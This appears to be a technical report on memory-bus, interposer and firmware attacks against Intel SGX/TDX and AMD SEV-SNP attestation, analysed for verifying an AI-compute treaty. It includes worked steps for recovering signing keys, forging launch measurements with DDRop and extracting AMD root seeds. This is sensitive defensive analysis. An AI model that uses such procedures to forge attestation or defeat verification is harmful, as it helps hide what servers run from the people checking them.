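The signer has a message with hash z = 3 and picks k = 11. It splits k into the base-4 digits 2 and 3, because 11 = 2 × 4 + 3. It looks up 2G, multiplies it by 4 and adds 3G to get 11G = (13, 10), so r = 13. The inverse of 11 modulo 19 is 7, because 7 × 11 = 77 = 4 × 19 + 1. Therefore s = 7 × (3 + 13 × 6) mod 19 = 567 mod 19 = 16. The signature is (13, 16).

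Beforehand, the attacker wrote the four points that the signer might look up to the address where the signer would later keep its temporary variable, and recorded the ciphertexts. In this example they are made up and only one byte long:

| Digit | Point | Ciphertext at that address |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero | 5E |
| 1 | (5, 1) | B3 |
| 2 | (6, 3) | 1C |
| 3 | (10, 6) | 9A |

During the signature, 1C and then 9A appear on the bus. The attacker reads off the digits 2 and 3 and gets k = 11. Then k·s − z = 11 × 16 − 3 = 173, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 19. The inverse of 13 modulo 19 is 3, so the private key is d = 3 × 2 = 6.

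In the real scheme, k has 256 bits and each digit covers five of them, so the attacker needs a little over fifty lookups in a list of 33 entries.

The attacker has to build the dictionary at the right address and under the same encryption keys. SGX makes this easy because, as Johnson and colleagues explain, all enclaves on a machine share the same memory encryption key. SGX separates enclaves with access checks inside the processor, not with encryption. The attacker can therefore write their own enclave, have it store the 33 points, and then let the operating system put the quoting enclave's variable at the same address.

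### WireTap

WireTap attacked a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and DDR4 memory. *Security Highlight* (2025), published by the measuring-equipment maker Keysight, describes the setup as a passive interposer connected to a logic analyzer, which records digital signals. The researchers slowed the memory bus to 1,333 million transfers per second so that their old analyzer could keep up.

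The attack recovered the quoting enclave's attestation key. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, this took under 45 minutes and less than $1,000 in hardware. The researchers then forged quotes, and Intel's verification library accepted them. They also tried the attack on four blockchain networks. One was Secret Network, a private-contract blockchain whose master secret van Schaik and colleagues had taken in 2022. On its test network, a forged quote was enough to join and receive the secret that protects the network's data.

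TEE.fail, published on October 28, showed that newer servers were vulnerable too. Six days before, Keysight had written that the weaknesses found earlier did not directly apply to DDR5 systems or Intel TDX, though it noted that the researchers hadn't been able to test TDX because their interposer only fitted DDR4.

### TEE.fail on Intel servers

TEE.fail used a fifth-generation Xeon, and Intel lists the affected DDR5 platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. WireTap had extracted an attestation key, while TEE.fail extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies attestation keys.

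Intel's signed Provisioning Certification Enclave holds the PCK and signs with it using ECDSA. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts in the table of multiples that the signing code uses, then matched each looked-up value to an entry. This let them recover the nonce from a single signing operation and use it to derive the PCK.

With the PCK, they could generate an attestation key on any computer and certify it themselves, without Intel's quoting enclave. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents, and the certificate chain still led back to Intel. TDX was also exposed because it relies on the same certification enclave as SGX and has no separate root of trust.

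The researchers' machine had an attestation status of UpToDate, Intel's best rating. Once Intel had fixes for Foreshadow and SGAxe, a verifier could block those attacks by refusing unpatched machines. That defense doesn't work here, because the machine already met the strictest requirement.

The researchers tried the forged reports on running services. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX to assemble transactions without letting the operators see them early. A malicious operator could extract secrets from it and trade ahead of its users without detection. The researchers also targeted dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary applications in TDX. They ran the applications without any protection while still passing attestation, including Nvidia's, for which they used a GPU report from a different computer.

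Protecting Intel's two signing enclaves better would not be enough. To show this, Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network's own enclave without extracting Intel's keys. They read the enclave's private key from the memory traffic and used it to obtain the network's master key. The same method can expose any secret that an application handles in small pieces, which would include the signing keys of whatever software two states had agreed to run.

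### AMD and ciphertext hiding

AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts memory deterministically, and for some time an attacker could read the ciphertext without an interposer. Wilke explains in a doctoral thesis on server TEEs that Intel's SGX and TDX stop software on the host from reading or writing the ciphertext, whereas SEV-SNP only stopped it from writing. A hostile hypervisor could therefore read a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext and watch it change.

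AMD responded with ciphertext hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 server processors that prevents the hypervisor from reading this memory. The check happens inside the processor, so it doesn't affect a device connected to the bus. Chuang and colleagues attached their interposer to a Zen 5 system with the feature and recovered ECDSA signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose signing code is constant-time.

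This result is weaker than the one on Intel because the stolen keys belonged to software in the virtual machine. TEE.fail does not claim to have extracted AMD's attestation key, which the AMD Secure Processor holds, so the attack doesn't let a host forge AMD reports from scratch.

A cheating host could still use the stolen keys. To avoid requesting a new report for every message, a verifier will often have the virtual machine put the hash of a public key into the report's 64-byte field, then trust any message signed with the matching private key. A host that has stolen that private key can sign messages as the virtual machine until the next attestation. If the agreed software signs its daily log of inference jobs this way, the host could forge the log. The verifier can limit the damage by frequently demanding new keys and a new report, but the host can repeat the theft on a machine it owns.

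### What happened to the $170,000 estimate

The best-known memory-bus attack before 2025 was Membuster. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues put an interposer into a PC with an Intel Core i5 processor and client SGX. The counters in client SGX hid the data, so the researchers recorded only the addresses, which travel unencrypted on ordinary memory buses. A spell checker looks up each word of a document in a table, and the addresses it reads show which words it is checking. From one uninterrupted run, the researchers recovered most of a confidential text.

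Membuster did not steal any keys. Constant-time code, which most serious cryptographic libraries use, visits the same addresses whatever the secret is, so an attacker who sees only addresses learns nothing about the secret. Server SGX also exposed repetitions in the data, which constant-time code does not protect against.

The price of equipment gave people a reason to play down such attacks. Membuster's survey of analyzers included one that cost $170,000, a figure Chuang and colleagues call "vastly overestimated" as the cost of a setup. Their comparison is slightly too favorable to their own work, because $170,000 was the purchase price of the most expensive device listed, and the survey also found analyzers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. The fall in cost was therefore closer to tenfold than to the 170-fold drop implied by the headline numbers.

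TEE.fail describes an interposer assembled with tweezers and a simple soldering iron from parts bought on secondhand marketplaces. CyberInsider reports that each DDR5 module has two separate channels, which makes probing one of them simpler than on DDR4.

A government could afford any of these prices. The low price also makes it harder for a verifier to learn that a state is preparing an attack. Export controls or intelligence services might reveal the purchase of a rare instrument, but nobody can monitor sales of obsolete lab equipment.

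### What the attacker still needs

The attacker must control the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, which makes sixteen channels with DDR5, and the TEE.fail setup watches only one. Chuang and colleagues therefore worked out how the processor distributes addresses across the modules and modified the operating system's kernel so that the target data landed on the channel with the interposer.

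The processor's caches are a further obstacle, since data that stays inside the chip never appears on the bus. The researchers flushed the caches to force the data out, and they used the operating system's control over memory pages to pause the enclave at the right moments, so they could match the recording to the steps of the signature. These steps would not hinder a host state, which can change the operating system on its own servers.

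The slowed memory bus is a more promising sign for a verifier. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that the earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and that slowing the bus made the tampering easier to notice. The agreed software could measure and report memory speed. However, the host only has to slow the bus while stealing the keys, which it can do before declaring the server to the verifier or during a maintenance stop. It can then remove the interposer and run the server at normal speed.

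The attacker also has to steal the key at each machine. If the verifier checks chip identities, a host that diverts 200 servers needs 200 keys. Processors in the same server share one identity, so one theft per server should be enough. At 45 minutes per theft, the upper figure for WireTap, one $1,000 set of equipment would take 150 hours to cover all 200 servers, or about four working weeks for one shift.

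Keysight describes WireTap as "Break Once, Run Everywhere." That is accurate for an open blockchain network that accepts any genuine Intel processor, but not for a verifier that accepts only processors in its inventory.

Such a verifier can also make the host repeat the work. Intel's recovery process gives an updated machine a new PCK, so if the verifier refuses quotes from the old version, the host has to attach the interposer to all 200 servers again, causing outages that the verifier can see. This is only a nuisance for a determined state, but it is one of the few ways ordinary updates still help against an attack they cannot prevent.

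### Why Intel can't patch it, and what software can do

Microcode controls how the processor's cores carry out instructions. A separate circuit, the memory encryption engine, encrypts and decrypts every block that moves to or from memory, and it computes the XTS formula in hardware. For the ciphertext to vary, that circuit would need a new input for each write, such as the counters in client SGX, and adding that input requires a new chip.

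The integrity mode that Intel recommends to defend against address-redirecting attacks does not help here, because it detects altered data and a passive interposer does not alter data.

The affected hardware will be in use for a long time. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its upcoming Xeon generation and focus on TDX, but will support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s. TDX attestation currently depends on SGX enclaves, so Intel will need to replace them, which may be a chance to protect the signing step better.

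Software can partly make up for what the hardware lacks by never writing a secret to memory twice in the same form. A program can XOR the secret with a new random number before each write and store the random number separately. The same digit then gives a different ciphertext each time, which makes the dictionary useless. Alternatively, the program can use half of each 16-byte block for data and the other half for a counter that goes up with each write, so that the whole block encrypts differently each time.

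Researchers have built tools that add such protection to existing programs. *Cipherfix* (2022) runs a program, tracks which memory locations receive secret data, and rewrites the binary to protect them, with a choice of three security levels. It doesn't need the source code. *CipherGuard* adds the protection in the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. *Zebrafix* (2025) uses the interleaving method.

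All of this slows the program down, so it makes sense only for cryptographic keys and similar secrets. It also depends on finding every place where a secret reaches memory. A hostile operating system can create more of these places by interrupting the program, which makes the processor save its registers to memory. Memory addresses also remain visible, as in the Membuster attack.

Two states could harden the software they agree on and build together, but not the certification enclave, which Intel writes and signs. Intel could in principle harden that enclave, raise its version number and let verifiers reject the old one. That would probably stop this particular way of reading the PCK, though Intel hasn't announced such a change.

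The other proposed defenses suit commercial users better than a treaty verifier. One is never to give a single attested machine access to everything, and another is to split keys among several parties. These protect a secret entrusted to a server. In a treaty, the danger is a false report about what the server is doing, and splitting keys doesn't make the report true. Some blockchain services have begun to accept only machines they know are in guarded cloud data centers, but this gives a verifier little assurance when the guards work for the host state.

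## BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop: making memory return the wrong data

WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus. A host can also interfere with memory so that the processor reads data that is out of date or belongs at another address. The data still decrypts because the processor encrypted it at some point. Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP do not provide freshness, the guarantee that data read from an address is the version last written there. Client SGX provided it with a counter tree.

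AMD and Intel rely on access control instead. The processor keeps a record of the memory that belongs to protected programs and blocks other software from writing there, so a hostile hypervisor can't put old ciphertext back. On this basis, AMD promised in a 2020 white paper that when a virtual machine reads a page of its private memory, "it must always read the value it last wrote." This guarantee holds only if each address always leads to the same memory cells and every write the processor sends reaches them. BadRAM and Battering RAM tampered with the addresses, and DDRop kept writes from reaching memory.

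### BadRAM: a module that overstates its size

Every memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size, speed and serial number. When a server starts, the BIOS reads this chip and sets up the processor's memory controller to match. Nothing checks whether the data on the chip is genuine. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) presents BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which researchers rewrote this data so that the module appeared to be twice its real size.

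A toy module with 16 locations, numbered 0 to 15, needs four address bits to pick one. The rewritten chip advertises 32 locations, so the processor sends five bits, and the module ignores the extra one. Address 19 is 10011 in binary, but the module uses only the last four bits, 0011, which makes 19 an alias of address 3. If location 3 belongs to a confidential virtual machine, the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to address 3. It doesn't block address 19, which it treats as a separate location, so the hypervisor can write to 19 and change the contents of location 3.

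The researchers tried this on a server with an AMD EPYC 7313P processor and DDR4 memory. They aimed the aliases at the Reverse Map Table, in which SEV-SNP records whether a virtual machine is using each page of physical memory and where the page belongs in that machine's address space. AMD bars the hypervisor from writing to this table but doesn't encrypt it, so the researchers could write new entries through an alias. This let them swap the addresses at which two of a virtual machine's pages appear to it. Both pages still decrypt because they stay in the same place in physical memory, but the virtual machine gets the contents of one when it reads the other.

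Attacks on older versions of SEV had already used such swaps to extract secrets. If the virtual machine runs a service that sends out data, the host can swap a secret page into the place of an ordinary one, and the service will send the secret. BadRAM also defeated attestation. The host could change a protected virtual machine however it liked without changing the attestation report, and it did not need AMD's attestation key.

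The equipment for rewriting the chip cost about $10. The attacker needs administrator rights on the server and has to handle one memory module once, but no extra hardware stays in the machine. An inspector could still read the chip and compare it with the module's real size, unless the host has already restored the original entry. The industry standard requires a lock against changes, but it also requires that someone holding the module can undo the lock. Some modules come without it. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* describes a follow-up on Windows PCs. After that, Corsair, which makes some modules without the lock, gave owners a way to switch it on.

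BadRAM did much less against Intel. According to SecurityWeek, SGX prevented attackers from replaying or corrupting ciphertext and revealed only write patterns. On server SGX and TDX, trusted firmware checks for aliases before enabling either feature. AMD then released firmware updates, and in its bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, it assigned the flaw a CVE number and rated its severity medium. AMD was willing to fix this physical attack, perhaps because some versions need no physical access, since the bulletin also lists the case where an attacker has administrator rights and the memory module lacks the required lock.

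### Battering RAM: waiting until the check is over

A startup check cannot detect aliases created later. Battering RAM, which researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published in 2025, puts an interposer between the processor and a DDR4 module. The attacker switches the interposer on after the firmware has finished searching for aliases, and the interposer then alters addresses on their way to the module. As with BadRAM, address 19 now leads to location 3.

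KU Leuven put the cost of the interposer at less than 50 euros and said the fixes for BadRAM had left the underlying hardware exposed.

The results on Intel were more serious because server SGX encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key. An attacker can capture a victim enclave's ciphertext, assign the same address to their own enclave, and use the interposer to return the captured ciphertext. Because the key and address match, the attacker's enclave reads the victim's data in plaintext. Intel describes the result as "arbitrary read/write access into Intel SGX-protected memory." SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, which prevents this method, but the attack still bypassed AMD's new startup check. AMD had patched BadRAM but announced no mitigation for Battering RAM.

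Battering RAM works only on DDR4 memory. DDR5 changed the format of the commands processors send to memory, which made the address trick impractical. For about a year, owners of newer servers therefore faced only passive attacks.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, makes memory drop writes without altering their addresses. A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds one, it discards the command and sends an alert. The DDRop interposer introduces an error into a write command and suppresses the alert, so the module discards the command and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old data stays in memory and decrypts without an error when the processor next reads that address.

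The parts for one interposer cost $159 if someone builds ten, not counting development and assembly. Installation takes minutes, and the attacker does the rest in software. The board's switches run at full DDR5 speed, so a verifier can't detect it by having the agreed software report a slow memory bus, which might have worked against TEE.fail. *REFault* (2025) had already described a low-cost board that alters DDR5 commands in transit, which its developers used to study another memory weakness. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the DDRop researchers say theirs is the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

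Dropping writes at random would mostly crash the server. The researchers needed a write whose absence gives the attacker control, and on Intel TDX they found one in the page tables. A page table translates the addresses a virtual machine uses into physical addresses. With ordinary virtual machines the hypervisor maintains these tables, but TDX gives the job to the TDX module, a piece of trusted firmware. The module keeps each virtual machine's tables in ordinary memory and encrypts them under that virtual machine's own key. The attack then goes like this:

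1. The attacker starts a confidential virtual machine of their own and arranges for a page of memory to hold data that looks like page-table entries. The entries point to physical addresses that the attacker wants to reach.
2. The hypervisor hands this page to the TDX module as a new page table for the same virtual machine.
3. The TDX module overwrites the page with empty entries. DDRop drops the writes.
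4. The page still contains the attacker's data. The encryption key is the right one, so the data decrypts into valid entries.
5. The attacker's virtual machine can now reach any physical address in the server, including the records that the TDX module keeps about each virtual machine.
6. The record for the attacker's own virtual machine contains its launch measurement, and TDX encrypts this record under the same key as well. The attacker overwrites the measurement with the one that belongs to the approved software.
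7. The virtual machine asks for an attestation report. The TDX module copies the false measurement into a genuine report.

Step 4 works every time. The host also knows which measurement it needs, because both states built the approved software and have its hash.

For the server in the treaty example, this is close to the worst case. The host's virtual machine can contain a training program and still report the measurement of the agreed inference software. Because the virtual machine is live, it can include the verifier's new challenge in its report. It can also put any weight hash, including W, in the 64 bytes of free data, and pass along real attestation reports from the GPUs, which don't cover the weights. The verifier gets complete, up-to-date evidence with valid signatures that is false about what the server is running.

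### TDX's two integrity modes

TDX has two modes. The default, logical integrity, stores an ownership bit with every 64 bytes of memory, much like the marker in server SGX (Intel, 2026). This stops software attacks.

The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a short authentication tag:

tag = MAC(secret key; encrypted data, value derived from the virtual machine's key and the address, ownership bit)

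Client SGX used almost the same formula but with a counter that went up on every write. Without the counter, the tag proves only that this data was once correct at this address under this key, not that it is current. In the steps above, the prepared page still has the valid tag that the processor gave it in step 1. Intel's table of security properties gives "No" for protection against replay by physical attackers, in both modes.

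The tag does help when the attacker tampers with someone else's virtual machine, because the keys then differ. The second attack on TDX shows this. Each virtual machine's record has a debug flag, normally off, that lets the hypervisor read the machine's memory through an official debugging interface. An attacker who has completed step 5 can overwrite a victim's record, but only with data encrypted under the attacker's key. When the TDX module decrypts that data with the victim's key, it gets random noise. The debug flag is a single bit, so the noise turns it on half the time.

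Each attempt therefore has a 50 percent chance of success. If failed attempts do no lasting damage, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 97 percent. After a successful attempt, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext and restores the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

Under cryptographic integrity, the tag would have to match by accident. Intel's paper gives the tag length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. Even at 28 bits, an accidental match would happen only about once in 268 million attempts. The attacker also wouldn't get many attempts because, according to Intel, the processor shuts down its protected mode when the most privileged TDX code uses data that failed the check.

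| What the attacker does with DDRop | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Puts false page tables into their own virtual machine | Works every time | Works |
| Corrupts another virtual machine's memory or records | Works | The tag check catches it |
| Turns on another virtual machine's debug flag | 50 percent chance per attempt | The tag check catches it |
| Forges the launch measurement of their own virtual machine | Works | Works |

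The stronger mode is very useful to cloud customers who fear that the provider will read or change their virtual machines, because the tag makes that much harder. However, Intel stores the tags in bits that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, which makes the memory less reliable.

A treaty verifier gains much less from the stronger mode. The host state owns every virtual machine on the server, including the one whose report it wants to falsify, so it never needs an attack that works across different keys. The stronger mode would be useful if the verifier ran its own virtual machine on the host's hardware, holding a secret the host must not learn, such as a key for signing logs. Even then, it wouldn't help against TEE.fail, which only reads memory.

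### AMD: a weaker result, and software that does the same

DDRop works less well against AMD. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that it can interfere with virtual machines under SEV-SNP, but they claim forged attestation reports only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the effect on AMD "more limited." DDRop can still leave a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server working with old data, and the harm depends on what that data was. For a treaty, the ability to forge attestation reports is what matters, because a host that controls the image can change the program anyway.

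The comparison makes AMD look better than it should, however, because researchers have forged reports on its servers without opening the case. Their attack also works by dropping writes. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the attack, which a group at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. The Infinity Fabric is the network inside an AMD processor that carries memory traffic between its parts. The motherboard's startup firmware, which the host controls, sets up some of its routes. In Fabricked, the firmware skips the calls that should lock the routes, then changes them so that the AMD Secure Processor's writes to the Reverse Map Table are dropped. The table never receives its proper starting values, yet SEV-SNP reports that it started successfully. The hypervisor can then read and write confidential virtual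 machines' memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100 percent success rate.

AMD issued firmware updates for three processor generations. In September 2026, *Mior* (2026) got the same result with a different routing change, which sends the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls instead of to memory. The startup checks pass because the device can return the values they require, but the real table stays uninitialized.

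Two other attacks made the processor use stale data without an interposer. *CacheWarp* interrupted a virtual machine at a chosen moment and discarded changes in the processor's cache that had not yet reached memory. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a setting that the hypervisor can use to make the Secure Processor ignore the caches when it copies a page, losing the virtual machine's latest changes.

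In principle, a manufacturer can fix flaws like these, and a verifier can then refuse reports from older firmware, which is an advantage over a flaw in the memory bus. But a host state needs only one unpublished flaw of this kind, and Mior followed Fabricked within five months.

### Where the false report comes from

The forgeries on AMD and TDX described above do not involve extracting an attestation key. The altered machine has to be running to produce the report, so the precautions that work differ from those against key extraction.

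An inventory of chips is the verifier's best protection against stolen keys, but it doesn't protect against DDRop, because the attestation report comes from the declared chip with the correct identity and only the measurement is false. Intel's recovery process doesn't help either, because it replaces stolen keys and DDRop doesn't steal any.

The host needs an interposer in every server it wants to hide, which for 200 servers comes to $31,800 in parts. The interposer has to be in place each time the host starts a new virtual machine with a false measurement. The host can't pull a memory module out of a running server, so it would have to shut the server down to remove the interposer before an inspection. Inspectors who arrive at short notice have a fair chance of finding one, and a wave of unexplained shutdowns just before a visit would be suspicious.

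Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM can also reach SGX attestation keys, so a host could install the interposer on a DDR4 server, take the key and remove the interposer the same day. DDRop also affects server SGX, though De Meulemeester and colleagues' forgery on TDX doesn't need a key.

### What would stop these attacks

The startup checks for aliases stop only BadRAM. Firmware could also look for the interposer itself at startup by sending a deliberately faulty command and checking whether the module's alert comes back. But an interposer with a switch can let the alert through during the test and block it later, just as Battering RAM evaded the alias check. Measuring the electrical timing of each module might be harder to fool, because a board in the signal path probably changes it slightly even when inactive. The verifier would need a trustworthy baseline for each server, recorded before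 the host could install anything. The test would also have to run in code signed by the chip maker, because De Meulemeester and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the BIOS, as a host state does.

Repeating the checks at random moments while the server runs would be better than checking only at startup. But DDRop needs to drop only a few writes, and the hypervisor decides when those writes happen, so random checks would mostly run while the interposer is inactive.

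Intel could instead change the TDX module so that it reads each new page table back from memory and refuses the page if it isn't empty. This would probably block the published method of forging a measurement, but it would slow things down somewhat. Any memory writes that the module doesn't read back would remain open to the same attack. SC Media reports that the researchers don't consider a simple software patch feasible.

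Restoring freshness would stop all three attacks, because the processor would reject old or misplaced data. It would require a new memory encryption engine, and Intel dropped the counter tree because of the loss of speed. A processor could instead keep counters only for small, critical structures, such as page tables and the TDX module's records. That should add much less overhead than covering a terabyte of memory, and it would stop this particular forgery, but the virtual machines' own data would remain open to replay. Neither fix can be added to servers already in use.

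For existing servers, the verifier can only inspect the hardware. An interposer is a visible board between a memory module and its slot, and an inspector who knows what to look for can find one. But a state with an electronics industry could presumably build the switches into a module that looks like any other. De Meulemeester and colleagues list swapping in modified modules during delivery among the ways to plant the device. Opening the server wouldn't reveal such a module, so the verifier would have to X-ray the modules, or supply them itself and seal them in place.

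## AMD's secure processor: voltage faults, firmware rollback and the root seed

An inspector who opens a server can look for an interposer, but can't see whether someone has already copied the processor's keys. On AMD servers, the AMD Secure Processor holds those keys. AMD redesigned them after researchers extracted one in 2019. Researchers defeated the new design in 2021 by opening the server, and another team defeated it in 2026 using only software.

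### One key for life

SEV, the first version of AMD's protection for virtual machines, dates from 2016. It gave each processor a single attestation key that never changed, and the firmware version was only a number in the attestation report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recounts an attack on this design that Buhren, Werling and Seifert demonstrated in 2019. An attacker could return the processor to older firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to run their own code on the Secure Processor, and copy the key. They could then write any version number into a report and sign it.

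AMD could fix the flaw in new firmware, but the fixed machine still had the same key. Both its genuine reports and the attacker's forgeries had valid signatures, and AMD had no way to revoke the key.

### A chain of hashes

AMD responded with SEV-SNP, which ties the attestation key to the firmware version. The Secure Processor repeatedly applies a one-way function to the root seed, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware.

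In a toy chain with four versions, the one-way function squares a number and keeps the last two digits, and the root seed is 37.

| Firmware version | Seed for that version | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (newest) | 37 | the root seed itself |
| 2 | 69 | 37² = 1369 |
| 1 | 61 | 69² = 4761 |
| 0 (oldest) | 21 | 61² = 3721 |

Going down the chain is easy. Firmware version 2 receives 69. Squaring it and keeping the last two digits gives 61, and doing the same to 61 gives 21. AMD allows this on purpose, because SEV-SNP lets an updated machine sign as an older version for compatibility.

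It is hard to compute a newer version's seed from an older one's. Suppose version 1 has a flaw and an attacker uses it to steal 61. To sign as version 2, the attacker needs a number whose square ends in 61. With two digits, only 19, 31, 69 and 81 qualify, and the attacker could quickly test all four against AMD's certificate. The real function, SHA-384, has 384-bit outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. So once AMD fixes the flaw and the verifier requires version 2, a host that rolls back to the flawed firmware gets a seed that it can't use to sign as version 2.

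The real version numbers run from 0 to 255:

seed(v) = SHA-384 applied 255 − v times to the root secret

Firmware numbered 255 therefore receives the root secret unhashed. AMD has no reason to release firmware with that number, but anyone who can make a chip run it can compute the seeds of every other version.

A server also has several pieces of firmware with their own version numbers, mainly the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main cores' microcode. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) worked out how AMD combines these version numbers in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. The chip hashes down to the bootloader's version, mixes in a fixed prefix, and uses the result as the top of a new hash chain for the next component.

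As a side effect, an attacker who holds the seed for an old bootloader can choose any version for the components after it, even 255, and get a valid key. Buhren and colleagues don't count this as a vulnerability, because the old bootloader is already insecure and runs with more privileges than the components whose versions the attacker raises. But a verifier must still set a minimum version for every component, because one that required only the latest microcode would accept the attacker's report.

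### A voltage drop during startup

The 2021 attack targeted the step in which the Secure Processor checks the public key used to verify its firmware. The processor's first code, stored in read-only memory on the chip, loads the key from flash memory on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a value built into the chip. If they match, the Secure Processor uses the key to check the signatures on the rest of its firmware.

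Buhren and colleagues put their own public key in the flash chip and signed their own firmware with the matching private key. Then they briefly lowered the Secure Processor's supply voltage while it was comparing the hashes. Hackers had already used this kind of fault on game consoles. Usually the comparison still failed or the processor crashed, but occasionally the comparison wrongly succeeded and the processor accepted the researchers' key.

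After a failed attempt, the attacker only has to reset the processor and try again. Each cycle took about three seconds, so the equipment made some 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. With the best settings, the attack worked about once in 510 attempts on Zen 1, AMD's first server generation with SEV, once in 580 on Zen 2, and once in 775 on Zen 3. The average time to a success was 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. These rates are rough, and those for Zen 2 and Zen 3 are based on only six successes each.

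The settings differ from one processor to the next. Finding them took about half an hour of manual work per processor, followed by an automated search that first succeeded in under six hours. The attack needs a microcontroller (about $30) and a flash programmer (about $12).

Buhren and colleagues extracted the old static key on all three generations. On Zen 3, the first generation with SEV-SNP, they also defeated the versioned key. They gave their firmware the version number 255 to obtain the value at the top of the chain. From that value they computed the chip's keys for every possible combination of versions. As proof, they signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone can check against public keys from AMD's servers. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to make an official statement.

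The weakness is that the version number is just a label in the firmware's header, and whoever controls the signing key can write any label, so attackers did not have to reverse the hash function. Buhren and colleagues suggested including a hash of the firmware in the key derivation. An attacker's firmware would then get a key that belongs only to that firmware and that AMD has never certified. The drawback is that even a harmless update would change the key, and an updated machine could no longer sign as an older version. Shen and Qin were still recommending a similar change in 2026.

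Chips can also monitor their own supply voltage and shut down when it dips, as modern smartcards do. Buhren and colleagues consider this promising, but they warn that a given detector might miss some voltage dips and that an attacker can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses.

A host with 200 declared single-processor servers would need up to six hours per processor to extract the root seeds, or at most about 1,200 hours of machine time. Ten sets of equipment, costing $420 in all, would finish within about five days. Because the processors sit in sockets, the host could probably do this on a test bench before declaring the servers, which would leave no sign on the declared motherboards. An update can replace a stolen Intel key, but the host would have to extract each AMD root seed only once because it stays the same for the life of the chip.

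A host can also leave the equipment in the server and use the fault to start modified SEV firmware. The measurement covers the virtual machine but not this firmware, so the reports still pass verification. But the host then needs a microcontroller in every server it wants to hide, and an inspector could find it.

### EPYC Milan in 2026

AMD treats physical attacks as out of scope, so it had no obligation to respond to the 2021 result. Shen and Qin obtained the same root seed on EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 server line, without opening the case. They chained two attacks they call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

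MilanLaunchy starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in November 2021 with hardly any detail. AMD encrypted Milan's early firmware and signed the encrypted version. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the firmware and runs the result without checking that it matches what AMD wrote. Someone who can swap the decryption key can therefore change what runs without invalidating the signature.

A second key, built into the chip and identical in every Milan processor, protects the decryption key. Once someone has extracted the built-in key from one Milan chip, by whatever means, it works against all of them, so the attack on each further machine can fairly be called "software-only".

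Decrypting with the wrong key normally produces garbage, but an attacker can try keys until the first four bytes happen to form a useful instruction. This takes around 2³² attempts, or a few minutes of computing. Getting two chosen instructions would take around 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is impractical, but one is enough if it jumps to code that the attacker has already placed in the Secure Processor's memory. Shen and Qin found that an attacker can place code there because, when a firmware image fails the signature check, the chip loads the backup image without first erasing the failed one.

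The server then starts normally and runs the attacker's code on its Secure Processor. The researchers replaced the firmware through the motherboard's remote-management controller, which any data center operator already uses.

AMD had prepared for this in 2021 by raising the bootloader's version number and no longer shipping encrypted firmware for Milan. But it couldn't fix the code in the chip's read-only memory, and Milan has nothing to stop a host from loading the old bootloader, so the flaw will stay exploitable for as long as these processors run. As AMD intended, the versioned key limits the attacker to the seed for the lowest version. In the toy chain, the attacker holds 21 and can't recover 37 from it.

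BadFuse gets around the lock on reading the root seed. When the Secure Processor starts, it reads the seed from the fuses and then blocks further reads until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin confirmed that this lock works. But the firmware also contains a function for burning fuses, which lets server makers tie a processor to their own motherboards, and the attacker's code can also use it on the fuses that hold the seed.

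A fuse can change only once, from 0 to 1, and burning one that already holds a 1 has no effect. An attacker can therefore learn a seed without reading it. If the seed is 0110, the attacker burns the first bit and restarts the server. The chip now derives a different key, so that bit was 0. Burning the second and third bits doesn't change the key, so both were 1. Burning the fourth changes the key again, so it was 0. The attacker now knows the seed was 0110, although all four fuses hold a 1.

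Recovering the 256-bit root seed takes 256 cold restarts, or about 21 hours if the server takes five minutes to restart. AMD had designed error-correcting codes and a checksum that should have made the chip refuse to start after a few changes to the seed, but it left them switched off.

Shen and Qin also found a quicker method. Milan has an undocumented set of fuses for the hash of a replacement public key. If an attacker burns the hash of their own key into these fuses, the chip trusts that key in place of AMD's. The attacker then signs firmware that has the version number 255 and receives the root seed, as in 2021 but without a voltage fault.

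With the seed, the attacker can sign a report for any firmware version, including ones that AMD hasn't released yet. Neither method requires the host to visit the machine, so it could use a script to extract the seeds of 200 servers at once over a day or two.

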